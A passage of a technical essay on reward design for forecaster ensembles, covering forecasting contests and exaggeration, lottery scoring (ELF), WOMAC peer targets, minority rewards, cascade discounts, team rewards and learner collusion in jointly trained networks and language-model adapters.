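Exaggeration also helps less when the noise in the forecasters' private readings is correlated. With the weight still at 0.618 and r at 1, it helps ten forecasters only if that correlation is below about 0.77.

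*The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer, 2013) studies a contest won by the closest guess. Each forecaster receives a common signal and a private one, and the private signals can be correlated. As the correlation rises, forecasters switch from a fixed strategy to a random one. The paper concludes that they exaggerate their private information under both strategies, and that the average of their strategic forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones.

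This favors contests only if the operator uses a plain average. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better methods of combining forecasts consistently outperform plain averaging and can make use of honest reports. In the ten-forecaster example, the correction described earlier reduces the honest average's error to 0.091, about half the contest's 0.184. An operator could correct the contest forecasts too, but would need to know how much the entrants had exaggerated, which depends on what each expected the others to do.

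### Visible entries and multiple entries

These results assume sealed entries. A forecaster that can see its rivals' entries has a large advantage. Suppose the first of two forecasters reports half its reading, and the second sees that report before entering. The second does best by guessing just above or just below the first, on whichever side its own evidence favours. With r = 1, it wins about 70 per cent of the time. Even with no reading of its own, it would win half the time by copying the report with a tiny adjustment, and so do as well as the first forecaster, which did honest work.

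The two reports are then almost identical, and their average has an expected squared error of 0.5, compared with 0.375 for two honest, sealed forecasts. The second forecaster's evidence affects only the direction of a tiny adjustment. The contest can therefore make forecasts more alike when they are open, even though it spreads them apart when they are sealed.

An operator with several entries can exploit a contest even more easily. If all the other entrants report 0.7, an operator that submits 0.69 and 0.71 wins the prize whatever happens. In the large contests that Frongillo and colleagues study, each entry wins about the same share of the prize, so an operator that submits 90 of the 100 entries can expect about 90 per cent of the prize without knowing more than anyone else. Limiting each operator to one entry removes this advantage only if the organiser can tell who runs which model.

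### Using a lottery to restore honesty

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest without randomness can make honesty strictly better than every other report. For each set of outcomes, such a contest picks one entrant as the winner, so a report can affect the result in only finitely many ways. But a forecaster can choose from infinitely many reports, so some of them must be equally good.

Their remedy, Event Lotteries Forecasting (ELF), scores each forecaster between 0 and 1 with a strictly proper rule, such as 1 minus the squared error. The scores then set each forecaster's chance in a lottery for the prize:

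chance of winning = 1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the others)

The differences from the average sum to zero, so the chances always add up to 1. As in training, subtracting the others' average doesn't change which report is best, so a forecaster has the highest chance of winning when it reports honestly. This holds even if it thinks its rivals know more. Dividing each score by the total would not work, because the total changes with the outcome and would push reports towards the less likely outcome.

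The lottery gives better forecasters a higher chance of winning, but often only slightly higher. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7, and two forecasters report 0.7 and 0.9. The first has a 46 per cent chance of the prize if the event happens and 66 per cent if it doesn't, or 52 per cent on average. For one event and two forecasters, Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no contest in which honesty is the best strategy can favour the better forecaster more strongly without sometimes favouring the worse one. With n entrants, nobody's chance can exceed 2/n, so in a group of ten, a perfect forecaster would win only 20 per cent of the time even if the other nine were completely wrong. The lottery also can't use scores without a lower limit, such as the logarithmic score.

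A second version for many events, I-ELF, runs a separate lottery on each event and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 1. Honesty remains optimal if what a forecaster learns about one event doesn't change its beliefs about the others. That condition could easily fail for questions about the same election or company.

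I-ELF needs many events to overcome the noise it adds. If every event were like the one above, the forecaster reporting 0.7 would need about 1,700 of them to have a 95 per cent chance of winning the most lotteries. If the two forecasters kept reporting 0.7 and 0.9, comparing their total Brier scores would give the same forecaster a 95 per cent chance of winning after about 57 events. Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues report in *WOMAC* (2025) that ELF needs a number of events proportional to n log n, while an ordinary contest with honest entrants needs a number proportional to log n. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) presents a third design, which achieves the log n rate by adding noise to the choice of winner but makes forecasters only approximately honest. As far as Srinivasan and colleagues know, no major competition has used either design.

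Both versions of ELF remove the contest's incentive to exaggerate, but a forecaster that sees a better forecast still raises its chance of winning by moving towards it, just as it would improve an individual score. An operator can also still raise its chance by entering copies of the same forecaster. Against nine rivals of equal accuracy, it has a 10 per cent chance of winning with one entry and a 53 per cent chance with ten copies.

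### Do many questions make an ordinary contest honest?

Adding more questions does not always make honesty the best strategy, although organisers often assume it does because luck evens out. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2025) gives a counterexample in which one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, while the others know nothing and believe each probability is 0.5. The informed forecaster improves its chance of winning by moving its forecasts halfway towards 0.5, however many events there are.

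For example, suppose the informed forecaster believes the likelier outcome of each of 32 events has a probability of 0.9, and all its rivals report 0.5. If it reports 0.9 each time, it loses to them when the less likely outcome happens in ten or more events. If it reports 0.7, it loses only when that happens in 13 or more. Monroe and colleagues compare this to a sports team that plays cautiously to protect its lead. The combined forecast suffers because its best-informed member reports a probability halfway between its own belief and its rivals' 0.5.

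But the gain from hedging can be very small. In this example, an honest forecaster wins about 99.9 per cent of the time. Hedging increases its chance of winning by less than 0.1 percentage points and raises its expected total Brier penalty from 2.9 to 4.2. If the forecaster's objective gave even slight weight to its score, it would be honest.

Monroe and colleagues also found conditions under which two forecasters are approximately honest in an ordinary contest. Each must be uncertain about the other's reports and believe that both have a realistic chance of winning. Under those conditions, a small improvement in a forecaster's expected score raises its chance of winning almost in proportion, so a forecaster that maximises its chance of winning also nearly maximises its expected score. The largest deviation from honesty on any event shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth root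 of the number of events.

This approach adds no noise, but the conditions it relies on may not last. If one forecaster is even slightly better, a long enough contest makes the likely winner obvious, which gives the leader a reason to hedge. With more than two strong entrants, each has to beat the best of the others, which may bring back the motive to exaggerate. Monroe and colleagues therefore suggest showing less information on leaderboards so entrants don't know how far ahead or behind they are.

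### Scoring entrants against their best peers

A single outcome is a noisy test of a forecast. If an event with a probability of 5 per cent happens, a forecaster that reported 6 per cent looks bad even though it was nearly right. Srinivasan and colleagues designed WOMAC, short for "Wisdom of the Most Accurate Crowd", to reduce this noise without a lottery. It has three steps:

1. For each entrant and question, a program sets aside that entrant's forecasts and uses the outcomes of other questions to learn how best to combine its peers' forecasts.
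2. It applies this combination to the peers' forecasts on the question to get a target.
3. It adds up each entrant's squared distances from its targets, and the entrant with the lowest total wins.

In the version Srinivasan and colleagues prefer, the target is the average forecast of the peers with the best records. On their data, a cutoff of roughly the top 5 per cent worked best.

They prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the target is the true probability and the forecasters' beliefs meet certain conditions. They also prove that a less noisy target makes the best forecaster more likely to win. They don't prove that forecasters will be honest when the target comes from their peers.

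The researchers tested WOMAC on two past competitions, one with 1,683 forecasters and 50 questions and one with 304 forecasters and 58 questions. They repeatedly scored forecasters on 5 to 40 questions and checked how well those scores predicted their squared errors on ten other questions. In both competitions, WOMAC scores predicted these errors better than ordinary scores did, which is good evidence that WOMAC measures skill with less noise. The tests can't show how people would forecast under WOMAC, because the participants had entered contests with ordinary rules.

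Entrants might try to predict their peers instead of the event. Srinivasan and colleagues think this unlikely, because outcomes determine which peers' forecasts make up the target. That protects the target from weak forecasters, but not from errors that the best forecasters share. If all of an entrant's peers report 0.8 for events that happen 60 per cent of the time, the average of the best peers is also 0.8, so an entrant that correctly reports 0.6 loses to those that copy the consensus. If an entrant's peers all agree with each other on each question, its best response is to match them, whatever they report.

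The ten-forecaster example shows how the pull can arise without copying. Suppose the target is the average report of nine equally skilled peers, each of which honestly reports half its reading. The tenth forecaster's best guess of a peer's reading is half its own, so its best guess of the target is a quarter of its own reading. To get as close as possible on average, it should report that quarter instead of the honest half. If the others reason the same way, their reports shrink too, and all ten end up reporting the shared mean of 0. The prize for coming first would counteract some of this pull, since matching the others exactly only produces a tie. The honesty proof avoids the problem because its main example assumes that forecasters have no shared starting point.

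A target fitted to outcomes is much safer. In the same example, the best estimate of T from nine peers' readings is their sum divided by 10, and the tenth forecaster's best guess of that estimate is 0.45 times its own reading, close to the 0.5 it would use if reporting honestly. Srinivasan and colleagues prefer the simple average because most competitions have more entrants than questions, which makes fitting unreliable. An operator with ten models and several hundred resolved questions has the opposite ratio, so it could use the fitted target. It would still have to exclude copies of an entrant's model from that entrant's peers, or the copies would help set each other's targets.

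### How contest forecasters behave in practice

Some people plan their entries around their rivals. Andrew Landgraf won Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict US college basketball results. Witkowski and colleagues report that he combined a model of the games with "a model of what the competitors are likely to submit" and searched for the entry most likely to win a prize.

Professional forecasters show a similar pattern. The error in an honest forecast can't be predicted from the forecast itself, but an exaggerated forecast tends to be too high when it is above what everyone expected and too low when it is below. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that studies of stock analysts' earnings forecasts found this kind of exaggeration. Another study found that analysts who forecast late tend to overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information, as a contest entrant might after seeing earlier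 entries.

Gemmi and Valchev (2023), in *Biased Surveys*, found that professional forecasters overreact to information that only they have and underreact to information they have in common. The bias was absent from a comparison set of forecasts, which suggests that incentives cause it. The incentive may be a contest, but Ottaviani and Sørensen note that forecasters who know they are skilled may also exaggerate to show their skill.

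These studies support the prediction that rivalry shifts weight to private information, but they don't test whether it makes the average more accurate. Testing that requires comparing the same kind of forecasters with and without a contest. Lee and Shi (2010) used a suitable design in *The Accuracy of Small-Group Estimation and the Wisdom of Crowds*. They had people estimate the prices of household items, and varied whether the setting was competitive or cooperative and whether participants could see others' estimates. An operator could repeat this with language models, using training rewards instead of prizes.

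The closest evidence for language models comes from Bereket and Leskovec's training experiment, described earlier. Dividing rewards by their spread had an effect similar to a contest's and made the model's probabilities less reliable. The model's samples competed only against each other, so the experiment doesn't show whether a contest would make different models' errors more independent.

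## Paying more for being right when others are wrong

A winner-take-all contest rewards only one forecaster, no matter how many were right. An operator can instead reward everyone who was right, and reward them more when few others were. A forecaster who repeats the popular answer then earns little, even if it is correct. Researchers have studied this mainly for yes-or-no answers combined by majority vote, so accuracy in this section means the share of questions answered correctly.

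### A group in which each agent watches one factor

*Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (Mann and Helbing, 2017) models a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether national output will rise above trend, that depends on many factors. Each factor has a weight and is equally likely to favour "yes" or "no", independently of the others. The outcome is the side whose factors have more total weight. Each agent can watch only one factor, and it votes for the side that factor favours.

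Agents choose what to watch by imitating those who earn more:

growth of a factor's share of agents = its share × (its watchers' expected reward − the average expected reward)

An agent that is wrong earns nothing. If z is the share of agents who were right, an agent that is right earns one of the following:

- a fixed reward of 1
- a market reward of 1/z
- a minority reward of 1 if z is below one half, and 0 otherwise

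The fixed and market rewards come from *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy* (Hong, Page and Riolo, 2012), which compares the market reward to a betting pool that the winners share. Mann and Helbing added the minority reward.

### Three factors, then four

Suppose three factors with weights 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 determine an outcome. Any two outweigh the third, so the outcome matches the direction in which at least two of them point. A factor points the wrong way only when the other two both point the opposite way, which happens a quarter of the time, so an agent that watches any one factor is right 75 per cent of the time. If all the agents watch the same factor, their majority vote is also right 75 per cent of the time. If a third of the agents watch each factor, the majority vote is always right, as it is for any split in which each factor has less than half the agents.

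Now suppose 60 per cent of the agents watch one factor and 20 per cent watch each of the others.

| Reward | Expected pay, crowded factor | Expected pay, either other factor | Where the group ends up | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.75 | 0.75 | Stays at 60/20/20 | 75% |
| Market | 0.88 | 1.19 | A third on each factor | 100% |
| Minority | 0 | 0.25 | Just under half on the crowded factor | 100% |

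Under the minority reward, agents watching the crowded factor earn nothing, because whenever they are right, at least 80 per cent of the group is right too. The other agents earn 1 whenever both of their factors oppose the crowded one. Agents leave the crowded factor until less than half the group is watching it, and then no agent earns anything.

The fixed reward neither breaks up a crowd nor creates one here, but chance can do either in a finite group. Hong and colleagues simulated 101 agents and five equally important factors. Under the fixed reward, the group was right 87.4 per cent of the time when agents experimented alone, and 84.8 per cent when they could also copy agents who had earned more. Under the market reward, the figures were 96.4 and 95.4 per cent.

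Market rewards already fall short with four factors if one outweighs any two of the others but not all three. An agent watching the dominant factor is right 87.5 per cent of the time. Hong and colleagues calculate that the market reward leaves 72 per cent of the agents on that factor, so the group does no better than one of those agents alone. A minority reward would go only to agents watching the other factors. This would push the dominant factor's share below half, and the group is always right when that share is below half.

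### Ten thousand factors

The gap widens as the number of factors grows. Mann and Helbing simulated up to 10,000 factors with random weights. Under the fixed reward, almost all the agents ended up watching the most important factor. With weights drawn evenly between 0 and 1, that factor matches the outcome only about 50.7 per cent of the time, so the group is barely more accurate than a coin toss.

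| Reward | Factors watched | Group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Market | Only the most important tenth | About 65% |
| None, attention spread evenly | All, equally | About 80% |
| Minority | All, in proportion to their weights | Close to 100% |

These figures can be checked with a formula. When no single factor dominates, the group's accuracy is approximately

1 − arccos(c)/π

where c is the correlation between the margin of the vote and the weighted sum that decides the outcome. Even attention gives a c of 0.87 and an accuracy of 83 per cent. Watching only the top tenth, in proportion to weight, gives a c of 0.52 and an accuracy of 67 per cent.

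Market rewards do worse than no reward because they penalize crowding too weakly. An agent watching the most important factor is right about 1.4 per cent more often than one watching the least important factor. When attention is spread evenly, each factor has only 0.01 per cent of the agents, and about half the group is right on a typical question whichever factor an agent watches. Moving to an important factor therefore makes an agent slightly more accurate and barely reduces its share of the prize. Hong and colleagues also tried paying 1/z², which pays even more for being right when few others are, but it did only a little better than 1/z.

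The minority reward pays agents for a correct answer only when most agents are wrong. On those questions, the factors that too few agents watch more often point to the correct answer, so the agents who watch them earn more and others copy them. The cutoff for counting as a minority has to be exactly one half. When Mann and Helbing moved it to 40 or 60 per cent, accuracy fell.

Mann and Helbing's 2016 draft extends the result to correlated factors, provided the number of effectively independent factors remains large. If all the factors always agree, they all give forecasters the same information, so no reward can add variety. This limit matters for language models because their errors overlap heavily before any reward applies.

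### Nobody earns anything when the majority is right

A group that splits its attention perfectly never earns a minority reward. If a good group's majority is right 99 per cent of the time, the average agent earns the reward on fewer than one question in 200.

This problem does not appear in Mann and Helbing's simulations because they rescale the rewards at every step so that the average agent earns 1. In this example, that multiplies each payment by more than 200. Mann and Helbing point out that rescaling changes only how fast the group moves, not where it ends up, and they compare it to dividing a fixed budget. This is correct for their equations, which use exact expected rewards, but real agents have to learn from the payments they receive. Out of 1,000 questions, about ten would pay anyone in this group, and larger payments would not make those ten more informative.

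The cost of watching a factor creates a second difficulty. Suppose it is 0.02 per question and the minority reward is 1. Fewer than half the agents earn the reward when the majority is wrong, so the average agent covers its costs only if the majority is wrong more than 4 per cent of the time. Once the majority's accuracy rises above 96 per cent, agents have reason to stop watching. An operator could raise the reward, but would have to keep raising it as the group improved.

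Mann and Helbing expect agents to move on to unsolved problems once payments stop. That may suit scientists who choose their own topics, but an ensemble has to answer whatever questions its operator sends.

### When the majority is wrong by bad luck

In the model, the factors fully determine the outcome, so the majority is wrong only when it has neglected a factor. Real events also involve luck, so a well-informed majority can be wrong by chance, and a minority reward then goes to agents who disagreed with it.

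In the three-factor example, suppose the outcome matches the side favoured by at least two factors 90 per cent of the time and goes the other way 10 per cent of the time. A third of the agents watch each factor. An agent earns a reward only when the outcome goes the unexpected way and its own factor was the odd one out, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.25, or 0.025. If an agent watches a coin toss instead, the probability is 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.05. Watching the coin gives no information about the outcome, but it earns twice the reward on average because the coin disagrees with the majority twice as often. Agents keep moving to the coin until a quarter of them watch it. If any more did, the coin would decide some votes. The group is still right 90 per cent of the time, but a quarter of its members contribute nothing.

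In this example, agents that can see the current vote can earn 0.1 per question without flipping a coin, by voting against the leading side. Voting with a secure majority earns nothing.

Votes can become almost meaningless if agents may vote as they like. Suppose eleven forecasters all believe an event has a probability of 0.7. If six vote "yes" and five vote "no", nobody gains by switching, because the switcher would end up in the majority. Six "no" votes and five "yes" votes are just as stable, but that majority is right only 30 per cent of the time. The market reward does better here because a large group splits about 70 to 30, as in the shared-prize contest described earlier. The majority then votes "yes", and the split reveals the shared belief.

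An operator that runs several agents can profit by making the group wrong. Suppose six independent agents split four to two for "yes", which is almost certainly correct, and one operator controls five more. If all five vote "yes", nobody earns anything. If one votes "yes" and four vote "no", "yes" loses by five votes to six, and the operator collects a reward for its one "yes" vote.

### Small groups and probability forecasts

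Mann and Helbing mostly assume a very large population. For finite groups, they report that minority rewards beat the alternatives when there are up to ten times as many factors as agents. A group using minority rewards can still be inaccurate. For example, ten agents facing 100 factors can watch at most ten of them, and even if they pick the ten most important, their majority vote is right only about 67 per cent of the time.

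Minority rewards are also hard to adapt to probabilities. An operator might reward a forecaster by its Brier score only when the average forecast was on the wrong side of 50 per cent. A forecaster that expects the average to be above 50 per cent then gets a reward only if the event doesn't happen, so its best strategy is to report 0 whatever it believes.

A milder version counts the Brier penalty twice when the average was on the wrong side. If the forecaster again expects an average above 50 per cent and believes the probability is q, its expected penalty is

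q(1 − p)² + 2(1 − q)p²

This is lowest at p = q/(2 − q), so a forecaster that believes the probability is 0.7 reports 0.54. An operator could undo the distortion if every forecaster knew which side of 50 per cent the average would be on. But if they all believe the probability is 0.6, they report 0.43, which moves the average below 50 per cent and reverses the incentive.

### Cancelling the pull of earlier choices

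A related reward can stop cascades when agents choose one after another. Mann (2022), in *Optimising Collective Accuracy Among Rational Individuals in Sequential Decision-Making with Competition*, considers agents whose private signals are each right with probability q. If earlier agents followed their own signals, each choice of an option multiplies the odds that it is correct by Q = q/(1 − q). Mann therefore divides the reward for a correct choice by Q for every earlier agent that made the same choice. The smaller reward for a popular option cancels the evidence from earlier choices, so each agent's decision depends only on its own signal.

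In the earlier cascade example, signals are right 70 per cent of the time, so Q is 7/3. After two "yes" announcements, a correct "yes" earns a reward of (3/7)², or about 0.18, while a correct "no" still earns 1.

| Third forecaster's signal | Expected reward for "yes" | Expected reward for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.93 × 0.18 = 0.17 | 0.07 × 1 = 0.07 |
| No | 0.70 × 0.18 = 0.13 | 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 |

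The third forecaster now follows its own signal, and so does everyone after it. A majority vote of 25 forecasters therefore regains the 98 per cent accuracy of independent votes, although each forecaster is less accurate than it would be if it copied.

Choosing the right discount requires knowing how reliable the signals are, but small mistakes do little harm. If the operator in this example divides by 2 instead of 7/3, forecasters follow their own signals until one option leads by six. The next forecaster then chooses the leading option whatever its signal, which lowers that option's reward enough for the following forecaster to use its own signal again. If the operator divides by 3, forecasters follow their own signals until one option leads by four, when even a forecaster whose signal favours that option chooses the other. Dividing by 6 is far too much, because the second forecaster always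 chooses the option the first did not, so its choice reveals nothing about its signal.

Mann's calculations for groups of up to 25 show the same pattern. With signals that are right two-thirds of the time, the majority is most accurate when the operator divides by 2. Weaker or somewhat stronger competition still beats a fixed reward, but very strong competition does worse. The margin for error is wider for larger groups and easier questions. Paying more for popular choices always reduces the majority's accuracy.

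With Q at 7/3, an operator never gives out more than 1.75 full rewards per question, however many agents take part. But late forecasters have little at stake. The first forecaster expects to earn 0.7 of a full reward. If the first nine split six to three, the tenth expects about 0.008, and its own signal contributes only about 0.002 of that, so it would have little reason to spend resources on evidence.

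Other penalties for popularity have less predictable effects. In *Congested Observational Learning*, Eyster, Galeotti and colleagues (2014) study a model in which agents pay a fee for each earlier agent that made the same choice, whether or not the choice is right. Large enough fees prevent permanent herds, but agents may then alternate between the options without revealing anything about their signals. When signals are right two-thirds of the time and there is no fee, the group's shared belief stays between 20 and 80 per cent. A fee of a tenth of the reward eventually moves it above 96 or below 4 per cent. A fee of a hundredth moves it above 99.6 or below 0.4 per cent, but more slowly.

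*Herding driven by the desire to differ* (2019) finds that a moderate penalty for joining a crowded option can even increase imitation. An agent needs stronger evidence to join when joining is penalized, so later agents learn more from its choice and may follow it.

### Tests with people, and none with language models

The closest experiment with people, *Herding with and without payoff externalities* (Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider, 2007), used a fee of this kind. In an online experiment, people in groups of 20 chose one after another between two investments. Each person could see the earlier choices and received a private tip that was right 60 per cent of the time. A correct choice earned 10 points. In 26 groups, people also paid 0.4 points for each earlier person who had made the same choice.

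With the fee, 27 per cent of the groups ended in an exact tie, compared with 9 per cent without it. The number of unbroken runs of the same choice rose only slightly, from 9.8 to 10.4 per group. People without the fee already followed their own tips 75 per cent of the time, compared with the 59 per cent that theory predicted, so there was less herding to prevent than in the models. The experiment doesn't show that the fee made majorities more accurate. An operator gets no answer from a tie, and people may have chosen the less popular investment just to save money.

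In *Herding and Contrarian Behavior in Financial Markets*, Drehmann, Oechssler and Roider used flexible prices instead of fees. The prices prevented herding, but some people bet against the trend, and prices rarely reached the correct value even after 20 decisions.

Neither experiment tested market or minority rewards as Mann and Helbing define them. In *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues (2019) consider it an open question whether incentives affect real groups as these models assume. They also point out that people can't tell which opinions are in the minority without knowing what others think, and knowing this also lets them copy others.

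No published experiment appears to have tested either reward on language models. Training with a minority reward would probably be slow, because every model would get no reward whenever the majority was right. If the majority was right on 85 per cent of 1,000 training questions, the models would have only 150 left to learn from, and on some of those the majority would have been wrong only by bad luck.

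## Paying every forecaster the ensemble's score

A team reward gives every forecaster the score of the combined forecast. Members gain nothing by beating each other, whereas a minority reward sets them against the group. Neural networks trained with a team reward have usually done worse than networks trained separately, even though the reward gives each member the same aim as the operator.

### Worse members and a better average

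In the ten-forecaster example, each member reports w times its private reading of T, and the combined error is (1 − w)² + w²/10. The derivative of this error with respect to w is −2(1 − w) + w/5, which is zero at w = 10/11.

| | Individual score | Team payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on own reading | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Member error | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Error correlation | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Effective number of forecasters | 1.8 | 9.2 |
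| Combined error | 0.275 | 0.091 |

The combined squared error falls by two-thirds, even though the typical member's rises by two-thirds. No reward could lower the combined error further. An operator can get the same combined error by paying for honest reports and correcting their average, as described earlier. Under the team payoff, the members make that correction themselves, which helps if they know better than the operator how noisy their readings are.

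The drawback is that a member's forecast doesn't show what it believes. A member with a reading of 2 believes that T is about 1 but reports 1.8. If the operator later wants one member's opinion, or wants to move that member to another ensemble, its past forecasts are misleading.

When every member receives the ensemble's score, a member that disagrees with the others does better by exaggerating its disagreement than by copying them. Suppose nine members' forecasts average 0.6, and the tenth sees them and concludes that the probability is 0.7. If it repeats 0.6, the ensemble's average stays at 0.6. To raise the average to 0.7, it would have to report 1.6, which is above the maximum of 1. It therefore reports 1, and the average becomes 0.64.

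### Effort, credit and coordination

Rewarding every member with the team's score gives members little reason to gather evidence. When nine members already have readings, a tenth reduces the combined error only from 1/10 to 1/11, or by 0.009. Under a sealed individual score, the same reading was worth 0.5 to the member that took it. If taking a reading reduces a member's reward by 0.04, as in the earlier example, members stop after the fourth reading, because a fifth is worth only 0.033. This assumes that each member receives the whole team score. If the operator instead divides one score among the ten, the first reading is worth 0.05 to the member that takes it and the second only 0.017, so only one member takes a reading and the combined error is at best 0.5.

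Economists call this problem moral hazard in teams, after a 1982 analysis by Bengt Holmström. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tested it with a game described in the prompt. A model could answer its own question for a reward of 0.35, or give up that reward and a further k to uncover a hazard facing another agent. Uncovering the hazard earned the pair a total of 1, of which the model received a share s. The pair gained if k was below 0.65, but the model gained only if s was above 0.35 + k, which with an equal split required k to be below 0.15.

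GPT-5.6 Sol never uncovered the hazard when its share was just below the threshold and always did when it was just above. Claude Opus 4.8 uncovered it 15 per cent of the time just below the threshold and 100 per cent just above. Fable 5 worked out the payoffs correctly but still uncovered the hazard 98 per cent of the time when it lost by doing so. Diluted rewards therefore discourage some models but not others. The tips described earlier did not make forecasts more accurate, but this game tested whether models would give up reward for information, not how well they could estimate. They chose between two actions whose payoffs they could calculate.

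Every member also gets the same reward regardless of its own forecast. Suppose nine members report 0.5, one reports 0.9, and the event happens. The 0.9 forecast lowers the team's Brier penalty from 0.25 to 0.21, and a training program that rewards this improvement reinforces the nine uninformative forecasts as strongly as the good one. Rewarding each member for its contribution is meant to solve this.

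A model can still learn from a shared reward. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to fill every role in teams of up to nine agents, without estimating what each agent contributed. Over 200 training steps, the teams' average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set rose from 46.3 to 51.8 per cent. These agents divided up work and talked to each other, which is quite different from averaging separate forecasts. The training also used large batches to get a usable signal.

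Coordination is harder than the formula for w suggests. If the other nine members each report half their reading, a member with reading x expects each of them to report x/4. Its best guess of T is x/2, so it should report 2.75x to bring the ensemble's average to x/2. If one member does this, the combined error falls from 0.275 to 0.174. If all ten make the same adjustment at once, the error rises to 3.8, which is worse than if everyone had reported 0. Members can avoid this by adjusting one at a time or by agreeing on a rule beforehand.

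Even a perfect rule for w doesn't determine the individual reports. If one member adds 5 to each of its reports and another subtracts 5 from each of its own, the average stays the same, and so does the team payoff.

### How learner collusion works

Jeffares and colleagues argue that offsetting shifts of this kind explain why joint training fails. Suppose two forecasters both believe that an event has a probability of 0.6. If both report 0.6, the expected Brier penalty is 0.24 for each of them and for their average. Now suppose one lowers its report to 0.3 and the other raises its to 0.9.

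| | Both report 0.6 | One reports 0.3, the other 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Expected member error | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Diversity term | 0 | 0.09 |
| Expected combined error | 0.24 | 0.24 |

The forecasts look diverse but add no new information. An individual score would penalize each forecaster by 0.09 for the shift, while the team payoff applies no penalty.

Training on the team's squared error doesn't close the gap either. The correction to each member's forecast is proportional to m − y, where m is the average forecast and y is the outcome. If the event happens, training raises forecasts of 0.3 and 0.9 by the same amount, although 0.3 was much further from the outcome.

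The shifts make the combined forecast worse when they stop cancelling out. If the lower forecaster drops out, the combined forecast rises to 0.9, and its expected penalty rises to 0.33. Networks learn their shifts on training examples, and the shifts may not cancel out on new ones. If one network is 0.3 too low on a new question and the other is only 0.1 too high, the average is 0.1 too low.

Jeffares and colleagues looked for three signs of collusion in networks that predicted numbers from four tabular datasets. They moved gradually from separate training to fully joint training:

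- Diversity stayed fairly low for most of the range, then shot up as training became fully joint, often to well above the combined error.
- Each network's forecasts had a constant offset from the ensemble's. Removing these offsets doesn't change the combined forecast, but it eliminated about half the diversity of the jointly trained networks.
- Dropping some of the networks at random greatly increased the error of jointly trained ensembles and barely affected the others.

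The constant offsets are the best evidence of collusion, because a network that adds the same amount to every forecast isn't contributing information. But on one of the four datasets, diversity increased with almost no effect on the combined error, so collusion doesn't always harm the combined forecast.

Joint training made image recognition much less accurate. Jeffares and colleagues trained ensembles of eight types of network on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Separately trained ensembles were more accurate in every case, by between 4 percentage points (73.1 against 68.9 per cent for three ResNet-34 networks) and 14 (56.3 against 42.7 per cent for five SqueezeNets). On two smaller image collections, jointly trained ensembles also had a larger gap between training and test loss, which is consistent with the idea that the shifts cancel only on training examples.

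### Is collusion the right explanation?

These results are from 2023, and later work disputes the cause. In *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026) point out that moving forecasts apart raises the members' average error by exactly as much as it raises diversity, and that joint training therefore doesn't reward collusion. The table above confirms this, but collusion can arise without a reward if nothing pulls the forecasts back together.

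They also report a case in which training on an average works. Their network identifies speech sounds from recordings of brain activity, and they averaged its outputs over 100 recordings of the same sound before scoring them. It identified 64 per cent of the sounds, compared with 57 per cent when they averaged the raw recordings and 11 per cent when they trained on single recordings and averaged afterwards. The method came first in six of seven settings. As in the ten-forecaster example, its probabilities for single recordings were less reliable, while those for groups tended to be more reliable.

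However, a single network processed all the recordings, which were interchangeable, so it could not add a fixed amount to one "member" and subtract it from another. The experiment therefore does not show whether separate networks would collude.

*Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* (Lin, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation for ensembles trained on the logarithmic score of their average probability. Under that score, the size of a member's correction on a question depends on its share of the total probability that the members gave to the right answer. If two members gave it 0.99 and 0.01, the second receives only 1 per cent of the correction, although it is the one that needs correcting. A member that becomes confidently wrong can stay that way as long as another member is right.

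Lin and colleagues tested this on language models. They attached eight adapters, small sets of extra parameters, to one base model, so each adapter acted as a separate member. They trained the eight together on 170,300 multiple-choice questions, varying the weight on the members' own losses. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on its training questions (lower is better).

| Weight on members' own loss | Loss of the average | Average loss of members |
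|---|---|---|
| 0 (team only) | 0.261 | 4.366 |
| 0.01 | 0.157 | 0.384 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.061 |
| 1 (separate training) | 0.004 | 0.005 |

A loss of 4.366 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 1.3 per cent (a geometric average), while the combined forecast gave it about 77 per cent. In a similar ensemble built on Llama 3.2-3B, every member did worse than guessing, and three of the eight chose the same answer letter on every question of one benchmark.

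Team-only training scored worst on the measure it was meant to improve, even on the questions it trained on. If collusion were the only problem, the loss should have been low on those questions and high on new ones. Lin and colleagues' explanation fits better, at least for these models. Collusion still explains the tabular experiments, which used squared error and so gave every member an equal correction.

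Joint training doesn't always go wrong. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Molecular Graphs via Ensemble Consensus* (2026) checked for collusion by comparing training with and without corrections that pass through the ensemble's prediction, and found no significant difference in error.

### Mixing the team's score with each member's own

Yong Liu and Xin Yao proposed a compromise in 1999, called negative correlation learning. It penalizes each network for its own error but gives it credit for its distance from the group mean. As *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) restates it, the ensemble minimizes

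average of (p − y)² − λ × average of (p − m)²

The second average is the diversity term, and λ sets its weight. By the squared-error identity given earlier, the whole expression equals (1 − λ) times the average member error plus λ times the combined error. With λ = 0, each network trains alone, and with λ = 1, the ensemble trains only on its combined error.

The correction to a member's forecast is proportional to

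(1 − λ)(p − y) + λ(m − y)

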